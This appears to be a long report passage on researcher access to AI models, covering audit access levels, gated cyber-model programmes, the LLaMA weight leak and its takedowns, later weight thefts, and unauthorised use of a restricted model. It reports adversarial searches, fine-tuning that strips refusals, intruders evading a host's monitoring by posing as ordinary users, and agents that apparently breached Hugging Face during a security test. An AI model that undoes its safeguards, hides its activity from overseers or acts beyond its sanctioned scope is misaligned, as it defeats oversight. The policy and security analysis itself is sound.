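Ordinary hosted access lets a researcher type questions and read answers, which auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors with only this access miss problems they could find with white-box access, meaning access to the weights and the model's internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune it. The paper covers audits of commercial systems, but its reasons apply to research in general.

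A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so an auditor who finds no harmful answers may have asked the wrong questions. White-box access allows a more directed search, because the auditor can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output. Such searches can find strings that look like gibberish but make a model misbehave, which human testers would be very unlikely to think of. Casper and colleagues point out that some of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models.

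Auditors also need fine-tuning access to test how easily further training would undo a model's refusals and expose the abilities they hide.

A model's internal activity can sometimes give evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Questioning the chatbot can reveal examples of this. But if a second program can't detect from the chatbot's internal activity whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative, the chatbot probably isn't using that information. This is stronger evidence than answers that show no tailoring, though Casper and colleagues admit the methods are imperfect. The second program may miss the information because it is a poor detector.

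*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box access. It treats queries as the minimum that any audit needs, because they test the particular system, show how it behaves in practice, and work whatever the model's design. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since source code or a description of the training can't replace tests of the finished model, even though those tests leave the gaps they describe.

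The table below applies Casper and colleagues' list of techniques to the four access options, with hosted access split in two.

| Study | Paper only | Hosted, questions only | Hosted, with deeper tools | Gated download | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating another team's experiment | No | While the host keeps the same version | While the host keeps the same version | Yes, if both teams have approval | Yes |
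| Interpretability (how the model works inside) | No | No | As far as the tools allow | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy attacks | No | Through prompts only | Prompts and some internal attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Bias tests | No | On answers | On answers and internal activity | On answers and internal activity | On answers and internal activity |
| Fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities | No | No | Under the host's rules | Yes | Yes |

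Hosted access is weakest for replication, because the provider can withdraw the model. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, from its API on February 1, 2027, and other teams won't be able to rerun API experiments on it after that. Someone who has downloaded a gated model can repeat a test ten years later, but colleagues who want to check the result still need approval to download the weights.

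Some studies need the training data as well as the weights. Casper and colleagues treat access to training data as a separate category, and note that audits of widely used datasets have uncovered hateful and child-abuse material. Privacy research often needs the data too. A researcher with the masked DarkBERT can try to make it produce a street address, but without the withheld text they can't easily tell whether the model memorised a real address or made one up.

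### How a host can offer deeper access

A host can give researchers much of what they need for white-box studies without letting them copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this *de facto* white-box access. The host provides tools that fine-tune the model, measure its internal activity or carry out a directed search for failures, and it runs them on its own machines. Shevlane suggests that researchers could upload an analysis program for the host to run. Casper and colleagues also describe a proposal in which researchers develop tests on a mock version of the model, to which they have complete access, and then submit the tests to run on the real one.

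It is hard for a host to decide which results are safe to return, because returning too much may expose the model, while too much caution will block useful studies. A small portion of the weights probably reveals little, but certain internal measurements can let someone work out the weights without downloading them. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over individual requests, and they consider designing a flexible and secure interface an open problem.

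Researchers can also examine a model's weights directly on secured computers at the developer's premises, but can't take them away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear site inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors. Contracts and penalties could reinforce the physical security, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors needn't be riskier than the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

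On-site work suits a few auditors studying a powerful model. It would be excessive for DarkBERT, and a doctoral student on another continent could rarely afford it. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for such access, and Casper and colleagues expect them to limit it unless the law requires otherwise.

### Trusted access to GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI expanded a form of hosted access that gives approved users a model that refuses fewer requests. It is meant to help people who defend computer systems, since the filters that block hackers also block them. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* offered security researchers more permissive models by invitation only. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August, many defenders were still running into high refusal rates.

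That month, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for people who test systems by attacking them with permission, and it adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI controls access to both through identity checks, monitoring and legal declarations.

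The gap between the levels is large. OpenAI tested how often its own models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for research on how attackers break into systems. The test concentrates on the riskiest kind of work, so Blue may help much more with everyday tasks.

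OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, because of the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only a small group of testers had access to Astra's full cyber capabilities. The group included the US government, companies in the trusted access programme, and other people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't tell whether they included any universities.

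By late November 2026, OpenAI had set out more detailed rules. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. This last criterion might favour academics who publish their methods.

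Blue normally leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place. Astra refuses fewer requests only for users in organisations with Red approval. Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. OpenAI describes Red as open to approved "business and enterprise organizations". It lists application routes for individuals, enterprises and governments, but not universities, and doesn't say whether a university could apply as an enterprise.

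An independent academic can therefore apply to the programme, but can't get Astra's reduced safeguards through the ordinary individual route. Someone who works for an approved organisation can get them, but may test only systems they own or have permission to test. Even Red has limited use for studying Astra itself, because it changes what the model will answer but doesn't give researchers the weights or let them see the model's internal activity.

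## How the LLaMA weights leaked and what Meta did about it

When Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, it offered researchers the model's weights instead of access through its own servers. Anyone could download the code for running the model, but people had to apply for the weights using a form linked from the research paper. The weights came in four sizes, under a non-commercial licence.

Meta opened applications for the LLaMA weights to academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories anywhere in the world. In its announcement, Meta didn't explain how it would check who the applicants were or whether they could keep the weights secure.

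Meta shared the weights mainly because few researchers could afford to train or run a large model. This limited their ability to understand how such models work and to reduce problems such as bias, toxicity and misinformation. A smaller model that performed well would let them test ideas with much less computing power. Meta said it was limiting access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", but didn't say what kind of misuse it meant.

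Many people without a research project also had reason to want LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on most tests. Anyone with the LLaMA file could also run it on their own machine, while outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's service.

### From the first torrent to the takedown notices

Most accounts date the leak to Friday, March 3, one week after the announcement, when someone posted a torrent for the weights on the message board 4chan. A torrent is a small file that lets people download a larger one from each other's computers. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly and several torrents were soon available.

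Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the first post on Thursday, at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time, in a chatbot thread on 4chan's technology board. Time zones don't explain the difference between the reported dates, because it was Thursday morning in New York at the time. The thread's regular readers may have had the link for some hours before anyone else noticed, or one of the dates may be wrong. The accounts also differ on what was leaked. Tech Newsday lists only the smallest and largest models, while the newsletter article *Runaway LLaMA* describes a link to the entire package.

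On March 3, a user also submitted a pull request (a proposed change that a project's owner can accept or reject) asking Meta to add the torrent link to LLaMA's official GitHub page. According to Analytics India Magazine, the request included the Google form that Meta was using for applications, apparently to mock the process. A second request included a torrent for an alternate set of weights. A second person may have leaked them, or someone may have just repackaged the first copy. On March 4, another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

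On March 6, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove those copies, and Hugging Face did so. A staff notice on one affected page, osanseviero's *Legal issue(s)*, reported that Meta considered the upload an unauthorised distribution of its property, and invited both the uploader and Meta to respond publicly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes the same wording but attributes it to GitHub, which seems to be a mistake.

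Two weeks later, on March 20, Meta (2023) also sent GitHub a takedown notice through an agent called OpSec Online. Meta complained about a repository (a project's collection of files) containing a script that downloaded the weights from another server. The agent accused GitHub of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads, which was broad enough to cover a script that contained no weights.

GitHub complied the next day and applied the notice to 403 repositories, made up of the original and its forks, which are copies made by other users. The agent had looked at what it called a representative number of forks and alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent. GitHub accepts such a claim against a whole network if the network has more than 100 repositories. The takedown removed a convenient way to download LLaMA but didn't affect the server that held the weights.

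### Who leaked the weights

Tech Newsday gives the 4chan user's name as "llamanon". The files were almost certainly real, since Meta didn't deny the leak when Vice asked about it, and it claimed the copies as its property in the takedown requests. But Meta hasn't published anything that identifies the person behind the username or shows how they got the weights.

Al-Sibai, in *Facebook's Powerful ChatGPT Competitor Leaks on 4Chan*, infers that someone with approved access probably leaked the weights. This is reasonable, because approved recipients were the main people outside Meta who had them. But the leaker could have been an impostor, or a colleague who copied a recipient's file. Meta told reporters that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", which is consistent with an impostor but too vague to show that there was one.

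Analytics India Magazine claims that the leaker forgot to remove a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks. If so, Meta could have found out whose copy was leaked. But Meta didn't mention an identifier in its announcement and isn't known to have accused anyone. The torrent stayed up over the following days, which the magazine treats as a sign that Meta had taken no action. This is weak evidence, because Meta could have known who leaked the weights and still been unable to stop the torrent.

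Meta hasn't published how many people had the weights by March 3. The only official figure is from July, when Meta (2023) reported that researchers had made more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA. That count may include refused and repeat requests, and many people may have applied only after the leak made the model famous. If Meta eventually approved a tenth of the requests, and each recipient had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, a leak would be almost certain according to the formula in the previous section.

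The evidence about vetting is also thin. The Decoder cites numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta granted access without much questioning, but those applicants may not have been typical. *Runaway LLaMA* mentions Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user who built a chatbot on LLaMA and said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. If he meant that Meta had approved him, Meta defined "researcher" fairly broadly. Still, the speed of the leak doesn't prove that the checks were poor, because even with strict checks, a single well-qualified recipient could have shared the file.

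### Why the torrent survived

The weights leaked through BitTorrent, which has no central store. A website such as Hugging Face can delete a file from its servers and stop everyone from downloading it there. BitTorrent divides a file into small pieces, which users download from one another while passing on the pieces they already have. The torrent contains a short digital fingerprint of each piece, and each user's software checks the pieces it receives against these fingerprints, so strangers can assemble an exact copy without trusting one another.

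BitTorrent also makes very large files easier to distribute. At two bytes per weight, the four LLaMA models total about 235 GB. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than five hours for one copy and about three weeks for 100 copies. With BitTorrent, the first person needs to upload little more than one copy, because the other participants pass the pieces to each other.

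Removing a web page that links to a torrent makes the file harder to find, but the copies remain on participants' computers, and anyone can repost the short link elsewhere in seconds. The file stays available as long as the participants who are online have all the pieces between them. To end the sharing, Meta would have had to persuade or compel every participant to stop, including people in countries where suing them would be hard.

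The takedown requests probably still put off some merely curious people who would have downloaded the weights from Hugging Face but not from a torrent posted on 4chan.

### Whether copyright protects weights

Meta could enforce its licence against the researchers who had agreed to it, but people who downloaded the torrent had made no agreement with Meta. To act against them, or against a website hosting their copies, Meta needed another legal right, and in its notices it claimed copyright.

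It isn't clear that Meta had a copyright on the weights. US copyright law protects original work by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that an alphabetical telephone directory wasn't original enough to qualify, however much effort had gone into compiling it. By that reasoning, the million GPU-hours that Meta spent training its largest model wouldn't entitle it to a copyright. The training software also adjusted the weights automatically, so nobody at Meta chose their values.

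Meta could reply that its engineers chose the text, the network's structure and the training settings, and that these creative choices shaped the weights. It could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which copyright protects. Meta would then have to show that choosing the process gave its engineers authorship of billions of numbers they couldn't have predicted, or that those numbers are instructions rather than data that a program reads. Both arguments seem weaker than the case against protection, but no court appears to have settled the matter, and judges in other countries could reach different conclusions.

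Meta's agent didn't address any of this in the GitHub notice. It identified the protected work only as "LLaMA", with a link to the announcement. Meta had published the code for running the model under a licence that let others redistribute it, so the complaint presumably concerned the weights. The agent stated under penalty of perjury that it had authority to act for the owner of the right, but it needed only a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised.

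The removals don't settle the question either. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a website can avoid liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a proper notice, so it has a strong reason to comply without first deciding who is right. GitHub says in its public archive of notices that posting one implies no judgment about the claim.

A user can contest the removal. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that GitHub waits 10 to 14 days after receiving an objection, then restores the material unless the copyright owner has started legal action. An uploader who objected could therefore have forced Meta to sue or let the material return. But the law requires objectors to give their name and address and accept a court's jurisdiction, which would put off most people who had shared leaked weights.

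### Meta's response and the senators' letter

Meta defended its approach from the start, telling Vice that it had shared LLaMA for research, as it had earlier models, and that "the current release strategy allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* that the company wouldn't give up its open research practices. Vice described the incident as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model, but Meta didn't use the word "leak" in its statement.

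On June 6, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023). They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely and appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked for answers to nine questions by June 15.

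Meta doesn't appear to have published a reply, though it may have answered privately. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment, although he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting that week. Blumenthal mentioned the letter at a hearing on July 25 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-108*) and complained that Meta had released the first LLaMA without much consideration of risk, but he didn't say in that exchange whether the company had replied. The table compares the senators' main questions with what can be learned from Meta's announcements and takedown notices.

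| What the senators asked | What Meta disclosed elsewhere |
|---|---|
| How many researchers did Meta approve? | Only the number of requests, more than 100,000 |
| How did it select and vet them? | The eligible groups, but not the checks |
| What safeguards did it use against a leak? | Case-by-case approval and a research licence; no technical safeguard |
| What did it do after the leak? | Takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub |
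| Had it considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines? | No answer |
| When should a model not be available to the public? | No answer |
| Did it train LLaMA on its customers' data? | The research paper had already said that all the data was publicly available |

The most important question Meta left unanswered is about hosted access. Meta said it wanted to help researchers who lacked computing power, and hosting the model would also have helped them, since they wouldn't have needed their own GPUs. Some studies need the weights, as the senators acknowledged. But Meta never explained publicly why every approved applicant needed a complete copy, or whether it could have offered most of them hosted access and given the weights to only a few.

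### Whether Meta had shared too freely

Critics complained that Meta had vetted recipients badly, which is hard to judge without knowing whom it approved. They also argued that it shouldn't have given the weights to so many people at all, because a leak was predictable. Solaiman's warning about this kind of gated access supports the second complaint.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was more worried about where the practice would lead. In remarks quoted by CyberScoop, he argued that nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed one raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability. He also thought Meta had a commercial incentive to be more open than its rivals, and feared a "race to the bottom" from tight control to maximum distribution. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the question, because it was building a closed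 model at the time.

The senators tried to show that LLaMA was already dangerous. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. This difference reflects how the two companies had trained their models more than it reflects the leak. Meta had released LLaMA without training it to refuse such requests, though fine-tuning could have undone such training anyway.

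Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, defended the release. He accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but told VentureBeat that it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models. He added that its largest version wasn't dramatically bigger than GPT-NeoX, an open-weight model with 20 billion weights. However, size is a poor guide to LLaMA's capabilities. It attracted attention because its smaller versions did better than much larger models.

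Manning also pointed out that a research institute funded by the United Arab Emirates had since released Falcon, a model with 40 billion weights that he considered even better. He concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. But Falcon was new in June, and LLaMA had leaked in March, when CyberScoop described it as the most powerful language model available to the public. Manning's comparison therefore suggests that the leak gave the public such a model a few months early, which is a smaller harm than the senators implied.

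Vipul Ved Prakash, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, thought the fear of spam was misplaced because spammers had much cheaper ways to write messages. His argument is persuasive for bulk advertising but less so for fraud, where a message tailored to the victim may be worth the extra cost. Prakash also had a stake in the debate because he ran Together, a company that was recreating LLaMA's training data to build open models.

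At the July hearing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned against uncontrolled release but called the risks from the open models released up to then "relatively limited". He was mainly worried about what more powerful models might do within two or three years, particularly in biology.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to find a middle way between secrecy and publication and had ended up "in the worst place of all". After the leak, members of the public who followed the rules still couldn't get LLaMA, while anyone willing to ignore them could. *Runaway LLaMA* illustrates this drawback with the example of Stanford researchers who had built a model called Alpaca on LLaMA but held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta.

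Meserole saw this as showing how hard it is to let people study a model's risks without making those risks easy to exploit. The newsletter concluded that developers should publish more openly, though the same facts could also support an argument for hosted access. About a week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use, and in July Meta released Llama 2 free of charge for research and commercial use.

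## Other cases in which restricted models escaped their intended users

LLaMA is the best-known leak of a language model, but other companies have also lost control of restricted weights. The table lists cases in which the developer, or the company hosting the model, has acknowledged that outsiders obtained weights. Most involve commercial models, and the list is probably incomplete.

| Route of escape | Model and date | Intended users | What escaped | Who confirmed it | Outcome |
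|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient shares the file (probable) | LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers | Weights | Meta, in takedown requests | Websites removed copies, but the torrent survived |
| Business partner shares the file | miqu, January 2024 | A few early customers of Mistral | Quantised weights with a watermark | Mistral's chief executive | Copies stayed in circulation |
| Intruder takes the file | NovelAI's image generator, October 2022 | Paying subscribers, through hosted access | Weights and source code | The company, in a public statement and a takedown notice | Links reappeared after a first complaint |
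| Intruder takes the file | Models belonging to customers of Fireworks AI, October 2026 | The customers themselves | Incomplete weights | Fireworks AI, in a security notice | No reports of public circulation by mid-November |

### How a customer's employee leaked miqu

In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted miqu-1-70b, a language model with about 70 billion weights. It spread through 4chan, and its quality surprised people who tried it. The Decoder reported that in most early community tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model the French company Mistral had published. On one benchmark, only GPT-4 did better.

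The model's quality made people suspect that it came from Mistral. VentureBeat described speculation that the company had leaked it on purpose, since Mistral was known for releasing new models with little or no announcement. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation on January 31 by blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" in a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduces. Mistral had trained the model from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to start working with a few selected customers quickly.

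Mensch also said that the leaked copy was watermarked, which makes miqu a rare public example of a watermarked model leaking. He didn't say whether the watermark helped Mistral find the source. Even a separate watermark for each customer would have identified only the customer, not the employee who leaked the model.

The leaked version was quantised, so nobody who downloaded it could recover the exact weights Mistral had trained. At four bits per weight, a model of this size takes up about 35 GB.

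Miqu is weak evidence that careful restrictions fail. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly", so the company may not have tried very hard to contain it. After the leak, he commented on Hugging Face that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and he did not publicly demand the file's removal. A developer who considered a model dangerous would presumably have chosen its customers more carefully and responded differently to a leak.

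The case does show that approving an organisation means relying on its staff. Mistral chose the customer, but the customer chose the employee.

### How intruders took weights from hosts

NovelAI is a subscription service for writing stories and generating images. Its image generator was derived from Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, and subscribers used it through the company's website without receiving the weights. In October 2022, within days of the generator's launch, an intruder broke into the company's code repositories. NovelAI announced that proprietary software and source code had leaked, and a torrent that included the image model soon circulated on 4chan.

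The company's first statement didn't mention weights, but its parent company, Anlatan, mentioned them in a takedown notice to GitHub. Anlatan complained that a user's repositories linked to leaked copies of its software and contained part of the system that ran its service. It said this was the second time it had caught the user distributing "our model and development code".

Image models were much smaller than the leading language models at the time. Stable Diffusion had roughly a billion weights, so a copy took minutes to download and ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Apart from size, the case applies directly to language models. NovelAI had never given its weights to subscribers, so checking subscribers could not have prevented the theft. The company needed to secure the places where it stored the weights, including access through its own developers' accounts.

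The Fireworks AI case shows that a developer can also lose weights through a company it pays to run or train its models. Fireworks provides computing and software for AI to more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), a report in The Record, describes two connected intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on October 6. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research and development machines, and the next day the intruder used that provider to reach the machines and run a program on them.

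Fireworks published its first notice on October 9. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had by then confirmed only that someone had accessed secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and had found no sign that model data had leaked. On November 9, it disclosed that the intruder had also accessed parts of datasets and some model weights belonging to a few customers.

It isn't clear what those weights were. 杨 calls them unfinished, and UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* refers to "partially created" models. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls them incomplete, which could also mean that the intruder got only part of a file. The difference matters to the owners because a model saved halfway through training usually runs, though worse than the finished one, while a fragment of a model may be useless by itself.

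The accounts also don't establish when the intruder got the weights. UNN links the theft to the first breach, in which case the October 9 notice missed it. 林 says the second breach exposed more customer data, so the notice may have been accurate when Fireworks published it. Either way, some customers waited weeks for details. The software company Notion told its users that Fireworks had notified it of the incident on November 2 and had warned it four days later that intruders might have accessed customer data.

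The attackers may have had little interest in the weights. Greig reports that Fireworks linked the breaches to a wave of attacks in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it. A thief who wants to resell access has no reason to post the weights publicly, so the theft may have become known only because Fireworks investigated the intrusion and told its customers.

### Llama 3.1 405B on the eve of its release

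Llama 3.1 405B was Meta's largest language model in 2024, with 405 billion weights. On the day Meta released the model, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that it had "allegedly" leaked through Hugging Face the day before and could be downloaded through 4chan.

The claim is plausible, because several people usually have access to a large model just before publication, including staff at the companies preparing to host it. But the table leaves the case out, because a newsletter repeating an allegation doesn't confirm it, and Meta doesn't appear to have acknowledged a leak.

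Even if the report was true, the leak changed little. Meta (2024) gives July 23 as the release date on its download page, where anyone who accepted a licence and shared their contact details could get the weights. At two bytes per weight, the file would be about 810 GB and take 18 hours to download at 100 megabits a second. Someone who started downloading a leaked copy the evening before would probably still have been waiting for it to finish when Meta published the official one.

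The early copy would have let people avoid Meta's licence and registration form, and it might have spoiled the company's announcement. But it couldn't have given the model to many people who would otherwise have lacked it, since the release was only a day away. A leak before publication is more serious if the developer is still testing the model for safety and might cancel the release, but Meta had already decided to publish this one.

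### Security incidents that didn't expose weights

News reports often describe an "AI leak" when only source code has leaked. In 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a tool that lets programmers work with its models. OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, calls this a leak of "AI Model Source Code" in its title. Because Claude Code sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers, its source code wouldn't let competitors run the model, though it could help them copy the tool.

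Mistral also faced reports of a new breach in September 2026, when someone offered its code for sale. The company denied that it had been hacked again, and Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code looked much like material leaked in May. The offer doesn't establish a new theft, let alone a theft of model weights.

A developer who vets every applicant for a model also depends on the security of the website that stores the weights. Hugging Face stores many gated research models, and an intrusion there in July 2026 could have affected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous system of AI agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, but it was still checking whether the intruders had accessed partners' or customers' data.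 The disclosure doesn't say that gated weights leaked. OpenAI later concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack during a security test.

Anthropic had another security incident in October. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports that outside researchers from Cathedral used an AI agent to get into the company's internal systems and accessed some sales, human resources and IT data. Anthropic said that they hadn't accessed model weights and that it had shut off the access the same day, but outsiders can't check this.

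### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, people used a restricted Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, without permission, but there is no evidence that they obtained its weights. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic kept it from general release for this reason when it announced the model on April 7. Instead, the company offered selected organisations hosted access under a programme called Project Glasswing. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them. The aim was to let defenders fix weaknesses before attackers could use a similar model to find them.

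Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source who feared reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. This evidence makes the account much stronger than the FraudGPT seller's claim to have DarkBERT.

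Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group also used information that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a company that helps AI developers train their models. Anthropic had chosen its official users carefully, but that did little to stop someone who could get in through a supplier.

Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome, so the public doesn't know when the company closed the group's access or whether anyone else had used the same route.

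Mythos ran on machines that the intruders didn't control, so Anthropic could shut them out by revoking the contractor's credentials or disconnecting the supplier. Mistral couldn't do the same with miqu, because every downloaded copy would have kept working even if Mistral had dropped the customer whose employee leaked the model.

The risk of being cut off also affects how intruders behave before anyone catches them. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, the Mythos group avoided cybersecurity work and asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them and shut them out. If that account is right, the risk of losing access kept them from using the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. People who run leaked weights on their own computers can't be cut off this way, so they don't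 have the same reason to hold back.

This protection works only if the host detects intruders or they fear being detected. The Mythos group had regular access for about two weeks before Bloomberg's report. A more malicious group could have spent that time looking for flaws in widely used software, and it would have kept its findings even after the host closed its accounts.

Criminals can also replace an account after losing it. Greig reports that Google's security teams found a growing market for stolen access to hosted models. Some victims' bills rose by more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

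### Why these cases give no leak rate

The proportion of restricted releases that have leaked is unknown, because neither the number of leaks nor the total number of restricted releases is known. The LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI cases therefore don't establish that restricted weights always leak.

Nobody keeps a register of restricted releases, and companies often share models privately with customers and partners. Anyone counting these releases would have to decide whether to include models that approve every access request automatically, and account for how long each model had been restricted.

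The list of known leaks is also incomplete. The leaks of LLaMA, miqu and NovelAI's model became public knowledge because someone posted the models where thousands of people could see them. A spy or a competitor would want to keep a stolen model secret, and a company that discovers such a theft may prefer not to announce it. Even a publicly posted model might go unnoticed if it were an obscure research model that few people could recognise.

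The number of publicly known leaks depends on three things:

known leaks = restricted releases × share that leak × share of leaks that become public

Suppose that four leaks are known. The invented figures below would all produce that number.

| Restricted releases | Share that leak | Share of leaks that become public | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 100% | 4 |
| 400 | 10% | 10% | 4 |
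| 400 | 1% | 100% | 4 |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 100% | 4 |

The cases are therefore consistent with a leak rate of either one in ten or one in a thousand. They show that restrictions can fail very quickly, and that one careless or hostile person can be enough. They provide much less evidence about academics, because LLaMA is the only case in the table that involved a release to researchers, and nobody has publicly established that an approved researcher leaked it. Mistral blamed a customer's employee, while intruders were responsible at NovelAI and Fireworks.

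Restricted models that didn't leak attract almost no attention. In May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and offered it to much the same groups as LLaMA, also under a noncommercial licence. No leak of OPT-175B made news as LLaMA's did. There is also no confirmed leak of the masked DarkBERT. The lack of a known leak doesn't prove that every recipient of either model kept the file private.

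If OPT-175B did stay within its approved group, the access restrictions may not be the reason. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 350 GB, and running it requires several expensive GPUs. Meta described its performance as comparable to GPT-3's, and the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests. Hobbyists therefore had much more reason to want LLaMA, which gave them a better model at less than a tenth of the size. LLaMA also came out nine months after OPT-175B, and in between, ChatGPT had drawn millions of new people to language models. Although the two access policies were nearly the same, a developer who judged LLaMA's risk of leaking by OPT-175B's apparent containment would have badly underestimated it.

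## What people did with leaked weights

One week after LLaMA leaked, a free program let people run it on a laptop without a GPU, and three days later someone had it working on a phone. University researchers turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. Critics predicted that spammers and fraudsters would also use it. Misuse is harder to trace than the technical work, which people published, and most of the documented cases from 2023 involve other models.

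### Running LLaMA on ordinary computers

The programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run LLaMA using only a computer's main processor, on March 10, 2023. He had already done the same for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, so the method didn't depend on the leak.

The main obstacle to running LLaMA on a laptop was memory. A computer has to hold the model's weights in memory and read nearly all of them for every token it generates. At two bytes per weight, even the smallest LLaMA model was too big for a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Quantising the weights to four bits made that model fit, and also made it faster because the computer had less data to read.

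In a simple version of the method, the program divides the weights into groups of 32 and stores one scaling factor per group. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the factor is 0.1. A weight of 0.33 then becomes the whole number 3, which the program later reads as 0.3. Each weight is slightly wrong, but many of the errors cancel when the program adds up thousands of products.

Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* reports that on March 11 a user ran the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, at 10 seconds per token. At that speed, a 100-word answer, or roughly 130 tokens, would have taken more than 20 minutes. On March 13, a Pixel 6 phone needed 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older Pixel 5 needed only one second, presumably because the software had improved.

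People still use llama.cpp, mostly with other models. It now runs open-weight models from Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI, and popular programs for using AI at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio, rely on it. By May 2026, more than 109,000 GitHub users had bookmarked the project.

### How Stanford built Alpaca for under $600

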